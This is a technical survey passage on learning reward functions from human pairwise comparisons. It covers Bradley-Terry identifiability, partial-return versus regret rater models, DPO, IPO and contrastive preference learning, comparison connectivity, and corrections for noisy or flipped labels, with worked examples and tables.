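Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward gap, so a rater with β = 2 who sees a gap of 1 chooses with the same probabilities as a rater with β = 1 who sees a gap of 2. We therefore cannot tell from any number of comparisons whether a rater is more consistent or has more at stake. Skalse and colleagues assume that β is known. Without that assumption, comparisons do not determine the reward's overall scale.

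Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, unless the objective also includes a term that doesn't scale with the reward. In the training objective for language models, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving λ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. So a value of λ that worked with one reward model may be wrong for another.

The ambiguity grows if the noise can vary between answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward and its own amount of normally distributed noise. Multiplying all the averages and noise levels by the same positive number does not change any choice probability. To resolve this, the paper adds judgments of single answers against two fixed thresholds, for example "acceptable" and "excellent". If the thresholds are 0 and 1, an answer that passes the lower one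 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time must have an average reward of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

If every pair can have its own β, because raters attend to some pairs more than others, the comparisons determine very little about the reward. A preference of 75% might then reflect a gap of 1.1 and full attention, or a gap of 11 and a tenth of the attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that any reward function that correctly orders the two options in each compared pair can fit the data perfectly, since each pair's β can be adjusted to match the observed preference. If inattentive raters also have a default answer, such as the first option, the comparisons don't even determine which option in a pair has the higher reward. More comparisons or a larger network would not resolve this ambiguity.

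### Why a rater's mistakes are informative

With β fixed at 1, if a rater picks the better of two options 75% of the time, the reward gap between them is ln 3, or 1.10. If she picks it 90% of the time, the gap is ln 9, or 2.20, which is twice as large. We can infer the sizes of these gaps only because she sometimes makes mistakes. If she always picked the better option, we would learn only which option is better. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy choices leave the reward less ambiguous than perfect ones do.

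Inferring the size of a reward gap from how often people prefer one option to another depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Under Bradley-Terry, a 99% preference implies a gap 4.2 times as large as a 75% preference does, but under Thurstone's model it implies a gap only 3.4 times as large.

Their theorems state what unlimited comparisons leave open in a given environment when β is known:

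| What the rater compares | Errors | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Bradley-Terry | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Whole episodes | Bradley-Terry | Rewards of unreachable steps; shaping |
| Segments of any length | None | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, almost everything except the order of the steps and which rewards are zero |
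| Whole episodes | None | At least the scale, the rewards of unreachable steps, and shaping |
| Gambles over whole episodes | None | Exactly the scale, the rewards of unreachable steps, and shaping |

Shaping adds a bonus to the reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a whole episode the bonuses and deductions cancel, apart from a fixed amount at the start, so the best behaviour stays the same.

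The first row is consistent with the problem of the added constant because Skalse and colleagues let raters compare segments of different lengths, including a single step with an empty segment. Comparing a step with an empty segment would reveal whether the step is worth more than nothing. But it is hard to see how anyone would put that question to a rater, and standard datasets don't contain such comparisons.

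Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations if the environment later changes. Suppose pulling a lever leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. An expert's decision to pull it depends only on the average reward of the two. If the lever later leads to A nine times in ten, a reward function learned from demonstrations may be badly wrong. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can take any value for actions whose consequences have changed. Noisy comparisons of segments determine the rewards of A and B separately, and leave undetermined only the rewards of steps that could not happen in the original environment.

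### A lottery that the order of outcomes can't settle

Knox and colleagues use a small example to show why the order of outcomes is not enough to determine the best action. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble with even odds of losing 10 or winning some amount. If the win is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the win is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should take the safe action, even though the order of outcomes is the same.

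A rater who never errs and judges only what happened in each clip prefers the win to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to the loss. She gives the same answers whether the reward for winning is 9 or 11, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine the best action when it depends on that difference.

Under Bradley-Terry the two cases give different choice probabilities, but the difference may be tiny. With β = 1, the rater picks the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9, so this rater's choices are nearly useless for telling the cases apart. A much noisier rater, with β = 0.1, picks the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, a difference that about a thousand comparisons could detect.

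Knox and colleagues also ran the experiment on grids with risky squares, using synthetic raters, 3,000 comparisons per grid and ten grids for each of four pairs of payoffs. The gamble was worth taking for some pairs but not others. When raters chose by outcome without error, learning succeeded on all ten grids for two pairs and on none for the other two. Adding Bradley-Terry noise fixed the failure for the pair with a win of 100 and a loss of 1,000. It did not fix the failure for the pair with a win of 1,000 and a loss of 50, probably because a rater almost never errs when the outcomes differ that much.

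The problem arises even without chance. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a reward of −10, or in two steps with a reward of −4 each. The two-step route is better, but it would be worse if its steps had a reward of −6 each. In both cases, an error-free rater who sees one step at a time prefers each step of the two-step route to the single step of the other, so these preferences can't determine which route is better. We need to know the sizes of rewards to add them up or average them over chance.

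The direct solution is to ask raters to compare the gamble with the safe outcome. A rater who prefers the gamble shows that the win is worth more than 10, even if she never makes errors. This is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical method of deriving numerical utilities from choices between lotteries, and it explains the last row of the table. Raters would reveal the same information if they judged the agent's decision rather than how it turned out.

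### Unanimous choices

When every rater prefers a to b, no finite reward gap fits the choices exactly. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy for a language model then never produces b, because an infinite gap outweighs any penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Raters often agree unanimously only because the sample is small. If raters prefer a to b 80% of the time, three of them will all pick a in 51% of cases. Most pairs are compared only once, so the result is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that a separate reward model gives some protection, because developers regularise it, for instance by penalising large weights, and this keeps the gaps between its rewards finite. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

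Their remedy, IPO, changes what the policy maximises. The new objective is the average probability that the policy's answer beats one drawn from the comparison data, minus the same penalty for drift. A probability can't exceed one, so a unanimous preference counts for only slightly more than a 99% preference. In practice, for each recorded choice of a over b, training minimises

( log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) − 1/(2λ) )²,

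where π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model. The target, 1/(2λ), is finite and shrinks as the penalty gets stronger.

The table shows how often each method's best policy gives answer a when only two answers are possible and the starting model gives each one half the time.

| Raters who prefer a | DPO, λ = 1 | DPO, λ = 10 | IPO, λ = 1 | IPO, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 51% | 52% | 50% |
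| 80% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

At λ = 10, if one rater in a hundred changes her mind, the DPO policy's probability of giving the preferred answer rises from 61% to 100%. The experiments by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues agree with the theory but involve only three or four possible answers, and the paper leaves tests on language models to later work.

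IPO has two limitations. An answer's average chance of winning depends on its opponents, so the best policy depends on which pairs the developers sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) works out this dependence explicitly. Under an exact Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, the reward gap between two answers is the same regardless of which other answers they are compared with. IPO's squared loss also controls only the ratio between answers that appear in the data. If raters compared only a with b, IPO fixes the odds of a against b but lets a third answer, c, take any share of the probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the policy can then drift without limit from the starting model, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

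### Which pairs to compare

In practice, developers collect comparisons for only some pairs of behaviours. If the behaviours fall into two groups, and no rater has compared a behaviour in one with a behaviour in the other, we can raise every reward in one group by the same amount without changing the predictions for any compared pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of comparisons that stay within separate domains, such as code. Such comparisons can't determine whether an answer in one domain is better than an answer in another.

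Finite reward estimates require slightly more than comparisons that link all the items. Consider a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, so that two items have arrows both ways if each has beaten the other at least once. The Bradley-Terry fit is finite, and unique up to an additive constant, only if the arrows lead from every item to every other, directly or through other items. If one group of items has won all its comparisons with another, the fitted reward gap between the groups grows without bound, as it does for a single pair when the preference is unanimous.

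A neural network relaxes these conditions, because behaviours with similar features share information even if no rater compared them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a measure of connectivity that also covers this case. For any two reward functions that the model could represent, we divide how much they disagree about the reward gaps in the training pairs by how much they disagree over the answers we want to judge. Connectivity, written κ here, is the smallest value of this ratio. It is zero if two reward functions can agree on all the training pairs and still differ on the answers we want to judge.

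For a plain list of items, κ depends only on the pattern of lines. With ten answers to one prompt, comparing all 45 pairs equally often gives a κ of 2.2, and comparing each of nine answers with the tenth gives 1.1. Comparing the answers in a chain (first with second, second with third, and so on) gives 0.11, because an error in any one comparison shifts the estimated rewards of all later answers relative to the earlier ones.

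The other quantity that matters is the margin, which is the true reward gap between two answers. If the reward model's error in a gap is smaller than the gap itself, it gets the order right. From this Pukdee and colleagues derive a guarantee that holds with high probability:

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a gap of at least k) − D·C / (k²κ).

It holds for any positive k, so we can use whichever value gives the strongest guarantee. D is a constant. C grows with the flexibility of the reward model and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Keeping the same guarantee therefore takes about four times as many comparisons if the connectivity is halved, and about sixteen times as many if all the gaps are halved. These are worst-case figures, and the number actually needed may be much lower.

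In experiments on synthetic data, Pukdee and colleagues trained a small network to score 16 items. Spreading the true scores out evenly, without changing their order, made the learned ranking more accurate, especially when comparisons were few and for pairs whose scores had been closest. They then varied the rejected answers from very bad to nearly as good as the winners. Both extremes reduced connectivity, from 3.3 with uniform sampling to 0.03 and 0.006. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the rejected answers to maximise connectivity helped only when the gaps between scores were already large.

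They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

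SHP had the smallest margins but outperformed the two datasets that concentrate on safety, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its better connectivity with the test questions. The evidence is weak because it comes from only four datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test questions were the same kind as its own.

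For a simple reward model, a developer can calculate connectivity before paying for any ratings, because it depends on which pairs the raters see and not on their answers. The margin can't be calculated this early because it depends on the true rewards, which nobody knows in advance. Pukdee and colleagues say that how best to improve connectivity on real data is still an open problem.

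## Deciding whether raters judge outcomes or decisions

The choice rule takes a number for each segment, usually its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside it. A rater who judged by partial return would ignore where the agent started and where it ended up. Knox and colleagues think this describes people poorly. They propose that raters judge by regret, which is how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Their experiment supports regret, but systems that assume partial return can work well even when raters judge by regret.

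### Two ways to score a segment

Both models keep the Bradley-Terry rule and differ only in the score. With R(a) for the summed rewards of segment a and β set to 1, the partial return model is

P(a over b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)).

Regret requires two more quantities. V(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Q(s, u) is the total it can expect if it takes action u first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The regret of one step is V(s) − Q(s, u), which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps, and the rater tends to pick the segment with less of it:

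regret(a) = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, u)],

P(a over b) = σ(regret(b) − regret(a)).

If actions have no random effects, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

regret(a) = V(start) − (R(a) + V(end)).

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, and it starts five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that the rater is equally likely to pick either. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that the rater picks the first clip 98% of the time.

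Knox and colleagues also describe a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one clip, the car heads straight for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. If the reward is −1 for a scrape and −100 for a crash, the first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second has −1, so a rater who judges by partial return prefers the first. A rater who judges by regret prefers the second. Its regret is 0 because the driver did as well as anyone could, while the first clip's regret is 100 because the driver started in a safe position and steered into a crash.

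The models also treat luck differently. Partial return favours buying a lottery ticket if the ticket wins, whereas regret counts the purchase as a mistake either way because Q averages over the possible outcomes. This is why regret-based choices determine the best behaviour even if raters never err. A third model scores a segment by R(a) + V(end) − V(start), which accounts for the change in the value of the agent's state but also gives the agent credit for luck. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) calls this score the change in expected return. It equals minus the regret when nothing is random.

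Partial return and regret give the same predictions if nothing is random and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates raters who compare whole episodes, partly to avoid partial-return labels on short clips that wouldn't match human judgments. But comparing whole episodes makes it harder for the learner to work out which steps mattered.

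### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on their delivery task, in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. The van gains 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the episode. Every other move loses 1 point on ordinary road or 2 on brick. A coin on the square adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. If a house or the edge of the grid blocks the van, it stays where it is but still loses the points for the road surface. The researchers designed the task so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route from most squares is not, which makes the test harder for the regret model.

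The researchers taught participants the rewards as dollar amounts. The participants read instructions, drove the van through practice maps that each introduced one or two rules, and then drove two episodes on the real map. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most three steps long, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

They also excluded 93 of the 143 participants, 58 because they scored too low on a survey about the rules and another 35 because they had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 provided 1,812 preferences.

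Because these raters knew the rewards, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment and see which predicted the choices better. They fitted only the scale of the rewards and measured the loss on held-out preferences. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave to a rater's actual answer.

| Model | Test loss | Typical probability |
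|---|---|---|
| Uninformed (always 50%) | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicts the choices better, but neither model predicts them well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so regret's advantage is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

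The fitted weights in the last row show where the regret model fails to match people's preferences. If we set the weight on partial return to 1, the regret model requires weights of −1 on the value of the starting state and 1 on the value of the final state, while the partial return model requires zero for both. The fitted weights were −0.53 and 0.94, so people weighted the van's final state almost as much as the regret model requires, but its starting state only about half as much.

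Knox and colleagues then split the preferences into smaller training sets, learned reward functions from them, and tested the resulting policies. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though regret's average score was almost always slightly higher. With 18 to 90 preferences, regret led to near-optimal driving more often. Partial return did this well only with the extra pairs that fix the constant, which the researchers had collected to help that model.

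Some of regret's advantage in learning does not depend on how people choose. On 100 randomly generated grids, the researchers had each model learn from simulated choices that followed that model exactly. The regret model still produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, so choices based on regret seem to carry more information about what to do.

### What regret requires of the rater and the learner

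The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best action. A weak chess player can't do this in most positions, and people often want AI systems for tasks in which they can't do it either. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a rater's false beliefs can then corrupt the learned reward. In its example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. In one clip it takes one step to the left, away from the treasure, and in the other it takes two steps towards it. A rater who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, prefers the first clip. If the learner correctly models the grid as not wrapping around and assumes that the rater does too, it can explain her choice only by assigning a large reward to the left-hand side.

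Marklund and Van Roy's alternative, the bootstrapped return, scores a segment by R(a) + V(end), where V is now the rater's own estimate of what will follow, correct or not. The learner fits V and the reward function together, so the rater's mistake about the grid ends up in V rather than in the reward function. The learner also recovers a suitable reward function if raters judge by partial return, since V can then be zero everywhere. Marklund and Van Roy support this with a theorem and simulations, which don't show how well the bootstrapped return describes real raters. *SP3O* (2026) relaxes the assumption differently, by requiring the rater to understand only what happens under the policy she is judging.

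Regret also takes a lot of computation. V and Q depend on the reward function, so each time training adjusts the reward, the learner would in principle have to solve the task again. Knox and colleagues avoided this in the delivery task by finding the best policies for 70 random reward functions and recording how many coins, roadblocks and so on each policy would run into from every square. The value of a policy under any new reward function is then a weighted sum of these counts, and they used the highest value among the policies to estimate V. This shortcut is still slower than fitting partial return, and it works only when the reward function is a weighted sum of known features, such as the six in the delivery task.

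### Advantage mistaken for reward

Most systems assume that raters judge by partial return. The standard method fits a number to each step so that the sums explain the raters' choices. If the raters judge by regret instead, these numbers are the optimal advantage, Q(s, u) − V(s), which is the negative of each step's regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens when a system treats the optimal advantage as a reward.

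If the learned advantages are exact, treating them as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the discount factor. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent gets the highest possible total, zero, only by always taking a best action. Learning can also be faster, because the advantage at each step already reflects long-term consequences. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward. This may help explain why human comparisons worked better than the true reward on Enduro.

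Learned advantages are not exact, however, so an added constant can become a problem again. In the example with a reward of −1 per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, bumping into a wall has −1, and a step away has −2. If the learned advantages are all 1.5 too high, each bump into the wall earns 0.5 points, and an agent that maximises its total can keep bumping into the wall forever.

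Knox and colleagues compared this use of the numbers with simply taking the action that has the highest number in each state, which doesn't change if a constant is added to every number. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the agent could collect a positive total by repeating a loop. If it could, it never finished the task, and if every loop had a negative total, it always headed for the end. Either behavior hurts performance when the best policy does the opposite. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of the task reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

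When there are few enough actions to check, an agent needs no reinforcement learning to pick the one with the highest advantage. But advantages are specific to one environment, while a reward function may still be right after the environment changes.

Assuming that raters judge by regret gives a different justification for how developers already train language models. Chatbot training usually treats each answer as a complete episode, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This is hard to justify if the reward model's output is a reward, because an answer affects the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question, for example, may be useful only because of the answer it makes possible two turns later. If raters judge by regret, the reward model's output is the answer's advantage, which already includes these later effects. Picking the answer with the highest output is then correct, without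 any change to the code.

This argument depends on raters thinking about later turns when they judge an answer, which Knox and colleagues assume but don't test. For a single exchange the distinction hardly matters, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. It would matter to a developer who wanted to sum rewards over a long conversation, because summing advantages as though they were rewards brings back the problem of the constant. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly adopts regret and uses it to derive a training rule similar to DPO.

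### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to use regret without computing V or Q. They start from a form of reinforcement learning that pays the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, with α as the strength of the bonus. Under this objective, the best policy π takes action u in state s with probability exp(A(s, u)/α), where A is the optimal advantage. Turned round, this means that A(s, u) = α log π(u|s). Substituting it into the regret model gives

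P(a over b) = σ( α Σ log π(u|s) over segment a − α Σ log π(u|s) over segment b ).

Training fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by making the actions in winning segments more probable relative to those in losing ones. There is no undetermined constant, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single step and both segments start from the same state.

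Hejna and colleagues compared contrastive preference learning with a baseline that learns a reward function and then applies reinforcement learning, using six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two segments and direct access to the robot's state, contrastive preference learning beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the policy worked from images, it and the baseline were about equal at that density of comparisons. It trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the baseline, and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million. But the preferences were generated from regret, so the results show only that the algorithm works when its model of the rater is right.

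Hejna and colleagues also tested contrastive preference learning on real human preferences, 100 or 500 per dataset, for simulated walking and hopping robots. The method beat the baseline on three of four datasets, but on the other it scored 48 against the baseline's 72. They suspect that those preferences didn't follow regret, because they came from one person who applied rules planned in advance. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models, and uses contrastive preference learning for regret.

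### Changing the rater to fit the model

Instead of looking for a model that fits raters, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make raters fit a model. They used the delivery task again and tried three interventions:

- They showed raters each segment's partial return or regret. This requires knowing the true reward, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all.
- They taught raters to calculate one of the two scores and gave them practice pairs with feedback. In a follow-up, raters learned this on the delivery task and then judged a different task with a spaceship.
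- They changed only the question. In place of "Which path do you prefer?", raters saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows how often raters chose the segment that the target model ranks higher. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had nine or ten.

| Intervention | Target model | Agreement without it | Agreement with it |
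|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training on another task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training on another task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

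Without any intervention, raters' preferences agreed more with regret than with partial return in all four experiments. This supports the original finding, but it also left less room to push raters further towards regret. Training for regret didn't carry over to the spaceship task, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. Raters trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and rated their own ability to work out the score at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0.

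Changing the wording of the question moved raters about ten percentage points towards partial return and took almost no effort. Christiano and colleagues asked their raters for the clip "in which better things happen". That is close to the partial-return wording, so their raters may have followed partial return more than the people in the delivery experiment did. In a version of the grid with tunnels that lead to random places, questions aimed at regret and at the change in expected return had no significant effect on agreement with either target.

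Closer agreement usually led to better learned rewards. In one exception, raters trained on partial return followed it much more closely than the control group, yet the partial return model learned poorly from their answers. The dataset had too few pairs in which one segment ends early, so the constant was poorly determined. Adding 50 simulated comparisons of this kind improved the results.

Another question is whether raters should follow a rule they don't believe in. After the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they agreed that the path with the higher score, by the measure they had learned, was better. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. A developer could collect judgments of both outcomes and decisions, as the researchers suggest, because they contain different information.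 For example, winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, even though buying the ticket was a mistake.

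## Allowing for random error in the ratings

Raters sometimes pick the option they like less, for instance because they misread an answer or press the wrong button. These mistakes may be more likely when the two options are close in reward, happen at the same rate on every pair, or depend on the rater. The Luce-Shepard rule allows only for mistakes that become more likely as the reward gap shrinks, a tendency that *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) calls an important property of human choice.

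The usual model of constant-rate errors assumes that the recorded answer is the reverse of the intended one with a fixed probability ε, called the flip rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% because half of random answers match the intended one by chance.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each rater her own rationality coefficient, β, to allow for differences in care. If two options are one unit of reward apart, a rater with β = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time and a rater with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. If the two raters share a reward function, the careful rater's log-odds are four times as large on every pair, so one can infer the ratio of their coefficients from their answers.

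### How flips distort the reward

If raters truly prefer a to b with probability p, and each rating is flipped with probability ε, then the recorded rating favors a with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With a flip rate of 20%, a true preference of 90% appears as 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these ratings gives a reward gap of 1.05, but the true gap is 2.20.

| True preference | Observed with 20% flips | True gap | Fitted gap | Share of the gap left |
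|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Random flips don't change the order within each pair as long as the flip rate is below 50%, but they shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. A policy trained on the resulting reward therefore puts too little weight on avoiding terrible answers, compared with making good answers slightly better. A smaller β shrinks every gap by the same factor, so it changes only the scale of the reward.

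Random flips also make the estimated reward gaps inconsistent with each other. Suppose that, without error, raters would prefer a to b 90% of the time and b to c 90% of the time. The true gap between a and c is then 4.39, so raters would prefer a to c 98.8% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels at random changes the three rates to 74%, 74% and 79%. The first two rates imply a gap of 2.09 between a and c, but the third implies 1.34. No set of rewards fits all three, so the model is misspecified. If raters judge the three pairs equally often, the best fit has a gap of 0.82 between a and b, 0.82 between b and c, and 1.64 between a and c.

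Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, give a formula that recovers the true gap from the gap g that fits the noisy data:

true gap = log[ (exp(g) − k) / (1 − k exp(g)) ], where k = ε/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.2, k is 0.25, and the formula corrects a gap of g = 1.05 back to 2.20. It has no solution when g is 1.39 or more, because no preference can appear stronger than 80% when 20% of the ratings are flipped.

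Given this ceiling, one way to measure the flip rate is to show raters pairs with an obvious answer and count how often they get them wrong. Ordinary pairs are less useful for this, because an observed 74% preference could be an underlying 90% preference with flips or an underlying 74% preference without any.

### Setting the rationality coefficient

A wrong β often does no harm, because it only rescales the learned rewards. The value of β matters when something else fixes their scale, for example when the learner also uses demonstrations or considers only reward functions of a certain size.

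Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied such a case in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their agent moved on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, with an unknown reward for each of four colours. The learner considered 1,000 candidate reward functions, all normalised to the same size.

To calibrate β, the researchers give a person a known reward function, ask her to answer questions as if it were her own, and choose the β that makes her answers most probable. In the simulations, 20 answers to comparison questions were enough to estimate β with an average error of 0.06. Reward functions learned with the estimated β produced about as good behaviour as those learned with the true β.

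Overestimating β was much more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose two options are one unit apart in reward and the rater picks the worse one by mistake. Under the true reward function, this answer has a probability of 27% if the learner assumes β = 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 if it assumes β = 10. A false reward function that happens to explain every answer then fits far better than the true one. A learner that assumes too small a β treats each answer as weaker evidence and stays uncertain for longer, which had little effect on behaviour in the simulations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in learning from demonstrations. With little data, slightly underestimating β even worked better than using its true value.

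A fitted β can also partly compensate for errors that aren't random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who judged an experience by its most intense moment, and people who were too optimistic about what would happen next. When these simulated people gave demonstrations, fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. For people who were both short-sighted and swayed by intense moments, regret (here the share of achievable reward that the agent missed) was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases.

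This is partly because the best β for short-sighted people was about the same for every reward function, while for optimists it varied, so a value calibrated on one reward function was wrong for the next. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted comparisons, within the limited range where an exact model of the bias could recover the reward.

The researchers then tried the method on seven people. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting helped with demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose which kind of question to ask, since fitting β led it to rely on comparisons.

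Calibration is limited because people may be more or less careful when they pretend to want something than when they judge for themselves, and because in many tasks nobody can write down a reward function for them to adopt.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for every comparison. An AI judge estimates the probability that a cognitive bias explains the rater's choice, and β falls from near 1 to near 0 as that estimate passes a threshold. Choices that the judge considers likely to be biased therefore have little effect on the reward model. The researchers tested the method on artificial labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the varying β preferred the unbiased answer more often than models trained with a fixed β. The method depends on the judge recognising the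 bias.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Developers can also correct for flips during training. Write ℓ(a) for the ordinary loss when the data record a as the winner, and ℓ(b) for the loss when they record b. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that ε is known and replace the loss for a recorded win of a with

[ (1 − ε) ℓ(a) − ε ℓ(b) ] / (1 − 2ε).

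To see why this works, suppose the rater meant to pick a. With probability 1 − ε the data record a, and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε they record b, and the loss is the same expression with a and b exchanged. The average is

ℓ(a) × [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) + ℓ(b) × [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)] / (1 − 2ε).

The second term is zero. In the first term, (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so the corrected loss is unbiased in the sense that its average is exactly ℓ(a), the loss on the answer the rater intended.

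The correction spreads the labels further apart. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 1.33 and −0.33. If the data show *a* as the preferred option 74% of the time, the average label is 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.90, which is the true rate of preference for *a*.

As the flip rate approaches 50%, the stretched labels grow without limit and nearly cancel. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The last column below follows from this bound.

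| Flip rate | Label for a win of a | Label for a win of b | Comparisons needed for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1× |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8× |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 25× |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 100× |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500× |

At exactly 50%, every answer is a coin toss and the formula divides by zero.

A second difficulty arises when each pair has only one recorded answer. Since ℓ(b) − ℓ(a) is the reward gap, the corrected loss equals ℓ(a) minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the gap. A network flexible enough to fit every record separately can lower this loss without limit by widening the gap. The flips cancel out only if the network has to pool evidence across pairs.

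Label smoothing, which language-model developers know as conservative DPO, is an older and simpler method that gives the recorded winner a label of 1 − ε instead of 1. This stops gaps from growing without limit, but shrinks them further instead of restoring them. In the example with a true preference of 90%, the average label becomes 0.64, which corresponds to a gap of 0.59.

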